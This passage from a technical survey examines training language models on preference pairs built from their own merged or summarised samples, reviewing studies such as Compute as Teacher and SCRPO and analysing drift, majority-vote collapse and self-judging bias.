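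Even so, this is useful evidence for summary targets, which are produced in a similar way. The model wrote the refusals with an extra instruction in its prompt and then trained on them as responses to the user's request. Text written under special instructions can therefore still be close enough to the policy's usual output to work as a chosen response.

The developer can check each summary by computing its average log-probability per token:

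$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The prompt $x$ must contain only what the user asked. If it also included the samples and the summarising instruction, almost any summary would look probable. Perplexity, the measure in the Bilibili report, is $e^{-\ell(y)}$.

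The average means little alone, so the developer should also compute it for the raw samples. Suppose the ten Curie samples score between −0.5 and −0.8, with a mean of −0.65, and a 30-token summary scores −1.1. The whole summary is then $e^{30 \times 0.45}$ (about 700,000) times less probable than a typical sample of the same length. Long texts easily produce ratios this large, so the ratio is less informative than the fact that the summary scores below all ten samples.

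A single summary scoring below all ten of its samples is weak evidence, because an ordinary eleventh sample would do so about 9% of the time. If half the summaries in the dataset score below all their samples, the summariser is clearly producing text that the policy wouldn't produce. Samples drawn at a low temperature make this test stricter because they contain fewer unlikely words than usual.

The remedy is to make the summarising instruction closer to the policy's normal style, or to generate several summaries and discard the improbable ones. Always keeping the most probable summary would be a mistake, because bland and repetitive text also has high probability. A summary's average word probability can hide a single odd phrase, so it makes sense to check the least probable few words as well.

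### Filtering the pairs

The most common filter limits the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. In DPO, a longer chosen response has more tokens whose probability can rise. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a 30-token response gains 1.5 and a 60-token response gains 3.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, trained a family of Japanese models on pairs of the models' own responses. They dropped every pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. They also had a language model score the responses for helpfulness out of ten, and kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. This left about 155,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. They don't report how that model performs when trained without these filters.

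The limit of 1.5 would remove many pairs in which the summary is a union, since merging tends to lengthen answers, as it did in Atomic Self-Consistency. But the policy could still learn to write more from pairs within the limit, for example if every chosen response were 1.3 times as long as the rejected one. The developer should also check that the chosen response is the longer one in only about half the pairs.

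The two texts in a pair also need a minimum difference in meaning. Embedding distance is a poor test of this, for the same reason that it can missort factual answers. It is better to run the entailment test on the two finished texts, using the part that defines the categories, and drop the pair if each entails the other. *LLM-jp-4* requires a minimum gap between judge scores, which serves a related purpose but depends on the judge recognising the better answer.

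The last filter checks for wording left over from the summarising step. A text search can find phrases such as "both responses", "the answers above" or "most of the samples", and a language model can check the remaining texts for subtler cases, such as "there is general agreement that". Some matches will be false positives, for example when the user has asked for a comparison of two answers. Regenerating the summary is safer than deleting the phrase, because deletion may leave a broken sentence.

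The filter should cover rejected summaries too. If such phrases appeared only there, the policy could learn to avoid them without learning anything about the facts.

### Training on the chosen summary alone

Many of these difficulties come from the rejected response, and a developer can avoid them by fine-tuning the policy to imitate the preferred summary. The loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which includes no second text whose style could reveal the label. The method also works on prompts that can't produce a pair because every sample gives the same answer. But this loss doesn't single out the mistake to avoid, and the policy copies whatever style the summary has.

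Choi and colleagues compared imitation with DPO, using the same chosen texts for both, by training three models on each of two datasets. Imitating the beam-search summaries raised AlignScore in two of the six cases and lowered it in four, at worst from 65.8 to 47.0. DPO raised it in all six, though one gain was only 0.4 points. Prasad and colleagues found a smaller gap between imitation and preference training on school maths.

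A developer can also combine the two losses, as ScPO does in a weighted form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the imitation term. The second term grows if the chosen summary becomes less probable, so it works against the failure in which both responses lose probability together. For summary targets, the imitation term also strengthens any flaw in the summary's style, so the checks on phrasing and probability matter just as much.

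## Results from training on merged responses

No published study tests the whole procedure, so the best evidence comes from studies that omit different parts of it. *HS-STaR* (2025) sorts a policy's responses into correct and incorrect ones, then builds its DPO pairs from existing samples. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) builds each pair by giving the policy separate instructions to write a response that merits 10 out of 10 and one that merits a lower score. It has no samples to sort or condense, and it labels each response by the instruction used to produce it. Such labels were a poor guide to quality in the Cantonese experiment described earlier.

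ROMA, described in the previous section, is the closest match, though it relies on known answers and does not summarise a second category. Most other experiments use merged text either as a reference for scoring samples or as a text to imitate.

### Scoring samples against a merged reference

Jayalath and colleagues call their method Compute as Teacher. At each training step, the policy answers a prompt eight times, and a frozen copy of the initial model merges the eight responses into one reference text. The merging prompt leaves out the user's question, which discourages the frozen model from answering it again. Leaving it out made no meaningful difference in a preliminary test. The reference then determines the reward for each response.

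On a maths problem, a sample earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference's and 0 if it doesn't. Health advice has no final answer to match, so the frozen model first turns the reference into a rubric, a list of at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o checks each sample against the rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria that the sample meets:

$$R(o) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{the judge finds that } o \text{ meets criterion } r_j\,\big]$$

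Here $o$ is the sampled response and $n$ is the number of criteria. For a question about mild hypertension, the criteria might include suggesting changes to diet and exercise, recommending a visit to a healthcare provider and avoiding a definitive diagnosis. A response that meets four out of five criteria scores 0.8.

The training algorithm, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), compares each sample's reward with the rewards of the other samples for the same prompt. Sample $i$, with reward $R_i$, has advantage $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$, where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the eight samples and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If five of eight maths answers match the reference, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each matching answer has an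 advantage of 0.77 and each of the others has −1.29. If all eight match, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt provides no training signal.

Jayalath and colleagues tested the method on three instruction-tuned models. The HealthBench test used 500 held-out health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. For MATH-500, the models trained on the 500 test problems without the answers. The table also includes the untrained model's score when it merges eight samples for every question.

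| Model | HealthBench, start | HealthBench, merging only | HealthBench, trained | MATH-500, start | MATH-500, merging only | MATH-500, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Training improved every model, and a trained model needs only one response per question, while merging needs eight samples and a ninth call to combine them. It is less certain that training scores higher than merging, because in a second set of measurements in the same paper, Qwen's merged answers scored 0.44 on HealthBench and 0.86 on MATH-500, both higher than the trained model's scores.

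The comparison with selection covers only Llama. On MATH-500, the model scored 0.53 when trained with the majority answer as the reference and 0.56 with merged references. Each figure has a standard error of 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance. Merging had a clearer advantage on HealthBench, where there is no majority answer to count. It scored 0.38, against 0.33 when the reference was the sample with the highest average word probability.

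The merged text accounts for only part of the gain on HealthBench. Llama improved from 0.29 to 0.38 with merging, and to 0.34 when the frozen model wrote its rubric from the question alone. About half of the gain was therefore available without merging, from a list of sensible criteria and a strong judge. The form of the judgement also mattered, since Llama's score fell to 0.18 when the judge used no rubric and decided directly whether a sample matched the reference.

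The gains level off once the policy's samples agree. Merging the trained model's samples produced answers hardly better than the samples themselves, so the model had little more to learn from them. A policy trained on summaries of semantic categories would face a similar limit, since a prompt whose sampled answers all agree yields no preference pair.

Compute as Teacher has no sorting step and no rejected text, but one of its checks suggests that reading several samples helps in itself. When Qwen read only one of its own maths solutions before writing a new one, the new solution scored 0.80, barely above the first one's 0.79. When it read eight, the new solution scored 0.85, compared with 0.81 for a majority vote.

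### Imitating a merged text

In the five-step procedure, the merged text is a training target. Jayalath and colleagues tried something similar by fine-tuning Gemma, Qwen and Llama to imitate the merged references. On HealthBench, Gemma's score rose from 0.35 to 0.37, Qwen's stayed at 0.39, and Llama's fell from 0.29 to 0.28. All three models did much better with reinforcement learning.

This result is a reason for caution about the procedure, but it doesn't show how DPO would perform on the same texts. Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation didn't use GPT-4o's judgements or fresh samples from an improving policy. It also had no worse response to contrast with the one being imitated.

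The merged texts also differed from ordinary samples in form. In the solutions that Jayalath and colleagues analysed, merged texts averaged 639 tokens and samples 634. But the merged texts had 53 lines on average instead of 81, fewer equations and much less step-by-step wording. A pair made of a merged text and a raw sample could therefore pass a length filter and still be distinguishable by form.

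Khairi and colleagues had more success training a model to imitate texts from stronger models. Five large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, each answered 10,000 prompts translated into nine languages. For one version of the dataset, a reward model selected the best of the five answers to each prompt, and for the other, Command A fused the five into one. The researchers then trained a 111-billion-parameter model on each version separately, with all other settings the same.

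| Training data | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash | Translation score (XCometXL) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.8% | 82.0 |
| Best of five answers | 43.8% | 83.0 |
| Five answers fused | 46.3% | 83.8 |

In open-ended chat, selection alone added 21 points and fusing another 2.5, so most of the gain came from the quality of the five models' answers. In translation, fusing accounted for nearly half of a much smaller gain. Fusing beat selection in all eleven languages of the chat test and all ten of the translation test. On geography questions that require reasoning, fused data gave more accurate answers in four out of five languages.

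This is the cleanest comparison of selected and merged texts as training targets, because both datasets came from the same answers. It doesn't show that a policy can produce equally useful targets from its own samples, which would vary less than the answers of five different models. The results also depended on model size. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from merged data than from selected data in translation, but not in open-ended chat. The model that merges the answers also seems to need a certain size before it can do so without special training.

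### Learning to turn drafts into an answer

A policy can also learn to merge responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this aggregation fine-tuning in *From Drafts to Answers*. (They are a different group from the one behind Generative Self-Aggregation.) Each training example contains a question, several draft answers and one merged answer, and the model learns to write the merged answer from the question and drafts.

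Li, Wang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, not yet trained to follow instructions, on about 64,000 questions. In the on-policy version, the model being trained wrote ten drafts for each question and a reward model picked the best five. In the off-policy version, other models wrote the drafts. In both, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the merged answers. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-scoring existing answer to each question, which is selection rather than merging.

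After training, a model could either answer directly or write five drafts and merge them over two rounds. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama, direct | Llama, merging drafts | Mistral, direct | Mistral, merging drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing answer | 8.0% | | 6.7% | |
| Merged answers, off-policy drafts | 20.3% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 33.8% |
| Merged answers, on-policy drafts | 21.5% | 41.3% | 23.4% | 30.7% |

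The direct answers improved a great deal, even though the models were trained only with drafts in the prompt. For the Llama model trained on its own drafts, merging also did better than having a reward model choose the best of eleven answers (32.7%), which takes about the same computation.

Qwen's writing probably explains part of the improvement, since the baseline did not use it. Two control experiments separate the effect of Qwen's writing from the effect of the drafts. In one, Llama trained on the same merged answers without the drafts in its prompt. In the other, the drafts stayed in the prompt, but Qwen's own direct answer replaced the merged one. Both controls did worse than the full method on school maths and on an instruction-following test.

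The five-step procedure also trains the policy without showing it the drafts. The base model assigned lower probability to the merged answers when it could not see the drafts, and the log-probability check in the previous section tests for this gap. Another model wrote these merged answers, so the gap may be smaller for summaries that the policy writes itself.

The models trained on ordinary answers did not improve on the maths and instruction tests when they merged their own drafts. Li, Feng and colleagues had found that untrained chat models merge well, so the skill may depend on earlier instruction training. A developer starting from a base model should check that it can summarise before building a dataset from its summaries.

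Li, Wang and colleagues also studied what makes a good set of drafts by sampling ten for each of 100 questions, merging every possible set of five, and scoring the 25,200 results with a reward model. More varied drafts led to better merged answers, but the quality of the drafts mattered more. This is mildly encouraging for summaries of a preferred category, where sorting reduces variety but should raise quality if the ordering rule is right.

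### Summaries that state the model's confidence

An earlier experiment merged samples to teach a model how confident to sound. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs in response to the same request. Claude 2 then condensed them into one paragraph that gave each claim a level of confidence based on how often it appeared. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to write such paragraphs directly, a step they call summary distillation. For the Curie question, the paragraph might give a 60% chance that her second prize was in chemistry and a 30% chance that it was in physics.

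To evaluate the paragraphs, a language model read each one and estimated the probability of possible answers to a related question, with instructions to ignore what it already knew. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the most probable answer was correct. Expected calibration error measures how far the stated confidence is from that accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\, \big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\,\big|$$

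where each $B_j$ is a group of questions answered with similar confidence and $N$ is the total number of questions. If a model is 80% confident about every answer and right on 60% of them, the error is 0.2.

| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA error | SciQ accuracy | SciQ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single samples | 61.2% | 0.388 | 55.1% | 0.449 |
| Trained on summaries | 61.0% | 0.166 | 54.9% | 0.313 |
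| Trained on summaries, then reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 0.108 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| Fresh summaries of eight samples | 63.7% | 0.112 | 57.9% | 0.295 |

The first two rows are a useful comparison because the single samples came from the same prompted model whose output Claude 2 summarised. Training on the summaries left accuracy unchanged and reduced the calibration error by more than half on TriviaQA. The trained model was about three percentage points less accurate than summaries made while answering, so it had not gained the full benefit of merging. Accuracy rose only with reinforcement learning, which used known answers.

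When the models wrote biographies, training on summaries raised the share of correct claims from 38.1% to 44.5%. Band and colleagues attribute this mostly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

The improvement in calibration is unlikely to carry over to the five-step procedure as it stands, because sorting by meaning removes the information that produced the improvement. A summary of the six correct Curie answers gives chemistry as fact, without mentioning the three answers that gave physics. A developer could tell the summariser what share of the samples fell into its category, but nobody appears to have tested this in a preference pair.

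### Pairing a revised text with a sample

The remaining experiment trains on preference pairs, but it revises texts one at a time. Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, wanted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write one-sentence summaries of documents without inventing facts. In their method, SCRPO, the same model does all the work:

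1. Write a summary of the document.
2. Split it into single facts and check each against the document. The hallucination score is the share of facts that the document does not support.
3. If the score is above zero, revise the summary with as few changes as possible.
4. Repeat these steps several times, then pair two of the results. The chosen response is the revised version of the least faulty summary, and the rejected response is the faultiest summary in its original form.

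Suppose three summaries have hallucination scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. The revised version of the first becomes the chosen response, and the unrevised third becomes the rejected one. Summaries that pass the check are left out. Training uses DPO with an added imitation term.

Hu and colleagues compared this with a version that skips the revision and pairs the least faulty original summary with the most faulty one. Both versions use the same model as judge, so the difference measures what the newly written text adds beyond selection. The scores below come from MiniCheck, an automatic measure of how well a document supports a summary.

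| Method | XSum (news) | CNN/DailyMail (news) | SAMSum (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Revising each summary, no training | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.470 |
| Imitating the revised summaries | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.498 |
| Pairs of original summaries | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| Revised summary chosen, original rejected | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |

Selecting a response accounted for 41% to 62% of the full improvement, and revising the chosen response accounted for the rest. Preference training also beat imitation on all three datasets. In a small human evaluation with 80 news articles, the trained model's summary was more faithful in 24% of comparisons and less faithful in 1%, and the rest were ties. People found little difference in overall quality.

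This is encouraging for pairs in which the policy writes the chosen response, especially since every chosen text was a revision and every rejected text was an original. Style alone could reveal which text was chosen in such a dataset, but the instruction to make minimal changes may have limited this risk. A merged summary would probably differ more from a raw sample than these lightly edited sentences differed from their originals.

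Hu and colleagues also tried pairing a single summary with its own revision, generating both with beam search. This gave the highest support scores on all three datasets (0.828, 0.876 and 0.566), but the summaries became less relevant and coherent. A model can avoid unsupported claims by leaving out more of the document, so the closer pairs may have taught it to be overcautious. These pairs did not cause the collapse that Choi and colleagues saw when training on similar texts, perhaps because of the imitation term.

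Model size again made a large difference. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen improved on XSum, while the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions became much less faithful after training. A very small model may be unable to find its own mistakes, in which case training on the preference pairs would reinforce them.

Summarising a document is also easier to check than most tasks, because the model can compare every claim with the source text. The Curie question comes with no source, so the same critique would have to rely on what the policy learned in training.

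### Which steps each study covers

The table sets these studies beside the five steps of the procedure, along with ScPO and Semantic Voting from the section on ordering rules.

| Study | 1. Samples from the policy | 2. Sorting by meaning | 3. What decides the order | 4. One text from several samples | 5. Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HS-STaR* | Yes | Correct or incorrect | A correctness check | No | Yes |
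| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Yes | No | A reward model | No | Yes |
| *Just Say What You Want* | Yes, written to order | No | The instruction | No | Yes |
| ScPO | Yes | By final answer | Votes | No | Yes |
| Semantic Voting | Yes | Keeps the largest group | Average similarity | No | Yes |
| ROMA | Yes | Keeps correct paths | Known answers, then merged over raw | Yes, chosen response only | Yes |
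| Compute as Teacher | Yes | No | Match with the merged text | Yes, by a frozen copy | No, reinforcement learning |
| Khairi and colleagues | No, from five other models | No | None | Yes, by Command A | No, imitation |
| Aggregation fine-tuning | In one version | No | None | Yes, by a larger model | No, imitation |
| Summary distillation | Yes | No, counts claims | None | Yes, by Claude 2 | No, imitation |
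| SCRPO | Yes | No | The model's own fact check | No, revises one text | Yes |

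## How self-generated supervision departs from true quality

Most of these studies train a policy on votes, similarity or a model's judgement, because these signals are available for any prompt. But developers want true quality, meaning how good a response is by a standard outside the model, such as verified facts or careful human judgement. The signals often agree with true quality at first, but the gap between them can grow as training continues, which is called drift.

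Almost all the experiments on drift use reinforcement learning on maths problems, with the policy's own votes or confidence as the reward. They show what happens when training relies for a long time on a rule that ranks responses without outside answers. None of them uses summaries as training targets.

### Errors that the samples share

A consensus summary removes rare errors well. Suppose the preferred category for the Curie question contains nine answers, and the policy gives Paris as her birthplace 30% of the time. The chance that at least five of the nine answers contain this claim is

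$$\sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.3^{\,j}\, 0.7^{\,9-j} = 0.099,$$

so the error appears in about 10% of summaries instead of 30% of answers. But if the policy makes the claim 70% of the time, it reaches a majority in about 90% of cases. With 25 samples, the two figures become 2% and 98%, so drawing more samples makes common errors more likely to survive.

The effect on DPO also depends on the rejected response. If that response is a raw sample with the same 70% chance of containing the false claim, the claim appears only in the chosen response in 27% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 7%, so on balance training makes the claim more likely. If the policy makes the claim 30% of the time, the two figures swap and training makes it less likely.

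Training a policy toward its own majority answer is useful when the policy is right more often than wrong. *SeRL* (2025), which uses majority votes as rewards, aims to make a single response after training as accurate as a vote over many responses was before.

### Repeated training in an idealised case

The same arithmetic can be repeated to see where several rounds of training lead, under four simplifying assumptions:

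- Each question has only two possible answers, the correct one and one false one.
- On half of the questions, the policy starts out correct 60% of the time. On the other half, it starts at 40%.
- In each round, the policy votes with nine samples per question. Within each half, its new accuracy equals the share of votes that the correct answer won.
- Training on one half has no effect on the other.

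| Rounds of training | Correct, first half | Correct, second half | Average accuracy | Chance that two samples agree | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% | 0.67 nats |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 61% | 0.58 nats |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 50% | 88% | 0.24 nats |
| 3 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% | under 0.01 nats |

Agreement rises in every round while average accuracy stays at 50%. A developer without known answers would see only the agreement. If 70% of the questions instead start at 60% correct, average accuracy rises from 54% to 59%, then 67%, and ends at 70%. Under these assumptions, average accuracy always ends at the share of questions on which the correct answer started with a majority.

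He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a similar result for reinforcement learning. They start from the same goal as DPO and give a response a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the majority answer has probability $p$, training to the optimum in one round changes this to

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

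With $\beta = 1$, the majority answer's probability rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, whether or not the answer is correct. He et al. conclude that the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Actual training takes smaller steps, so the probability rises more slowly than the formula implies.

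He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident responses. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. On two of the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

### Correct answers in the minority

A majority vote rejects a correct answer that is in the minority, as in the reversed Curie example. A different way of counting votes might seem to offer a solution. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, study how to combine answers from several models. If model $i$ is right with probability $x_i$ on questions with $K$ options, its vote should have the weight

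$$w_i = \log \frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1 - x_i}.$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One strong model can therefore outvote five weak ones, so a correct minority can win. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate on average, assuming that the models answer independently once the correct answer is fixed. They also estimate the weights without knowing the correct answers, using correlations between the models' answers, and report consistently better results than majority voting.

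However, samples from one policy all have the same expected accuracy, so they all get the same weight. As Ai and colleagues point out, the best rule is then a plain majority vote. Only a minority of samples answer the Curie question correctly, so selecting their answer requires information from another source, such as another model or a known answer.

A rule from research on human crowds picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. It often picks the correct answer even when most people are wrong. For language models, under the same assumptions, the rule does not give the correct answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does.

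Merging handles this problem better than recounting because it sometimes recovers a minority answer or one that no sample contained. A developer could merge all ten samples first and then prefer the category that matches the merged answer, much as Compute as Teacher scores its samples. This would help only when the model can work out the right answer from conflicting ones, which is more likely with a maths problem than with a fact it has learned wrongly.

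### Models that judge their own text

If the policy judges the categories instead, it introduces another bias, because models tend to favour their own text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with GPT-3.5's. Llama's own summary may sometimes be better, so they also took a majority vote of three outside judges: Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted Llama's preference as unjustified if it chose its own summary and the outside judges chose GPT-3.5's.

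Each pair was shown in both orders, and pairs were dropped if the order changed the decision. Llama still tended to favour its own summaries when it could identify which ones it had written. Adding a warning about this bias to the prompt corrected none of the unjustified choices.

A policy's bias toward its own writing matters less when it wrote both responses, because authorship gives neither an advantage. The bias matters more if one response comes from a person or another model. It can also distort the final evaluation, because a policy that compares its own answers with another model's may report an improvement that outside judges wouldn't find.

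Self-judgement is more reliable when checking an answer is easier than finding it, which is not the case for the Curie question. He et al. trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Each model's judgements of its own solutions were used as the reward. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model found incorrect solutions that passed its own check. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising.

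### Preferences that do not fit together

The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO requires all comparisons to follow from one set of values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested a similar assumption with prices. Suppose a language model values one hotel room at $300 and another at $240, and the rooms cost $250 and $220, so the first deal is worth $50 to the buyer and the second $20. If asked to compare the deals directly, the language model should answer that the second room would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive.

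Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. No model's answers fitted a single set of values. The direct comparison differed detectably from the separate valuations in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of cases, the two methods clearly favoured opposite deals.

DPO pairs use only the order, which usually survived, and a rule that counts samples avoids the problem. Ford and colleagues didn't test comparisons of written responses or measure whether people would be more consistent, but their results suggest that scoring responses separately and comparing them directly could produce different pairs from the same model.

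Inconsistent preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out what this does when each round's policy supplies the responses for the next. They mainly analyse IPO, a close relative of DPO, and find similar behaviour in DPO. Their update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\, \exp\Big(b \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

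- $\pi_t(i)$ is the probability of response $i$ in round $t$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$.
- $\mu_t$ is the mix of responses used for comparison. A share $\lambda$ comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$.
- $\alpha$ is 0 if the reference model stays fixed at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and 1 if each round uses the latest policy as its reference.
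- $b$ is the strength of each update. (Chen and colleagues call it $\beta$, but a larger value permits larger changes, the opposite of $\beta$ in DPO.)

If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, and all samples come from the current policy, then with $\alpha = 0.9$ the policy keeps oscillating between them when $b$ is above about 2.5. With $\alpha = 1$, it oscillates no matter how small the updates are.

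If the preferences instead form a consistent ranking, setting $\alpha = 1$ eventually moves all the probability to the top response. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but strong updates can still leave almost no probability for the other responses. Chen and colleagues found both patterns in simulations based on human ratings, with four responses per prompt, but did not train a language model.

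Starting each round from the latest policy, using it as the reference and drawing all samples from it sets both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 1. In the ranked case, this favours the response people consider best. But when the policy also supplies the preferences, the response that comes to dominate may be the one the policy already wrote most often.

### Lost hedges and false confidence

Summarising can reduce variety before training begins. Suppose 30% of the correct Curie answers add that the date of the second prize may be wrong. A consensus summary of nine answers keeps this caveat only 10% of the time. If the policy learned to include the caveat at that rate, the next round's summaries would keep it less than 0.1% of the time.

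Later samples would then agree more and contain fewer doubts, even though the policy had learned nothing about the prizes. This also weakens checks that depend on disagreement between samples. In the idealised case, semantic entropy falls equally for questions the policy gets right and those it gets wrong. ScPO's vote-based weights would grow for both.

The five-step procedure limits this effect because it drops prompts from training when all their samples agree. After two rounds of the idealised case, about 56% of the questions would already give nine matching answers, and for half of those questions the shared answer would be false.

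No study appears to have measured how quickly hedges disappear when a policy trains on summaries of its own categories. Stating how often each claim occurs, as summary distillation does, might preserve them.

### What happens in longer training

Training on majority votes often works very well at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that this method, at its best point, roughly doubled a model's average score on held-out maths tests. Early in training, the gains were similar to those from training on known answers, but performance could collapse with longer training.

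He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. The model's agreement with its own majority answer kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for moving away from the reference model, but results eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

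Other self-assessed rewards failed more obviously. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, a measure of how sharply the model favours particular next words.

Stability also depends heavily on the starting model. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples stayed stable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a maths-specialised model working on maths problems stayed stable with majority voting. A general model of the same size collapsed on science questions.

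Collapse also depends on the number of problems. He et al. found that training for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more consistently did. This is surprising if training on each problem only sharpens the answer to that problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the result with a model in which the problems influence one another.

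Each problem in Ding's model has two answers, and $z_i$ is the log-odds of one of them on problem $i$. Part of $z_i$ belongs to that problem alone, and part is common to all problems, such as a general tendency to answer with a certain number or format. For a vote of three samples, the average change is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

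- $N$ is the number of problems and $\eta$ the step size.
- $p$ is the probability of the answer, so $F$ is positive when that answer has the majority.
- $\langle F \rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems.
- $\lambda$ is the strength of the common part. (It is unrelated to $\lambda$ in the previous formula.)

The $1/N$ term makes the model more certain of its majority answer to each problem, and it weakens as the number of problems grows. The other term adds up the influence of all the problems and doesn't weaken. A small bias shared across the problems grows while the answer probabilities stay between 21% and 79%. A larger dataset keeps them in that range for longer, and the bias may become strong enough to give every problem the same answer.

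In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at about $N = 2.6 / (\lambda^2 \log(F^*/F))$ problems, where $F$ is the starting value and $F^* = 0.096$ is the largest value it can reach. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is about 370 problems if majority answers start at 60% and about 10,000 if they start at 75%, so a more confident policy can train on far more data before it collapses.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the common part prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. The theory therefore offers a plausible cause of collapse but does not establish what dataset size would be safe.

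### Why wrong votes can still help

Shared weights can also help the developer. He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. Training on these answers still improved the model's results on two maths contests. The idealised case can't explain this, since it assumes that training on some questions has no effect on others.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Training adds up the updates from many prompts and applies them to the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push in the same direction. In a batch of 256 prompts, equally large errors add up to about 16 times a single error if their directions are unrelated, but 256 times if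 they all point the same way.

They tested this on five models and found that the average update from majority votes pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the average update from known answers. They then corrupted the known labels in two ways. In one test, they flipped labels at random. In the other, they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows how closely the resulting updates matched the direction given by the true labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. (Values slightly above 1 are estimation errors.)

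| Labels flipped (approximate) | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

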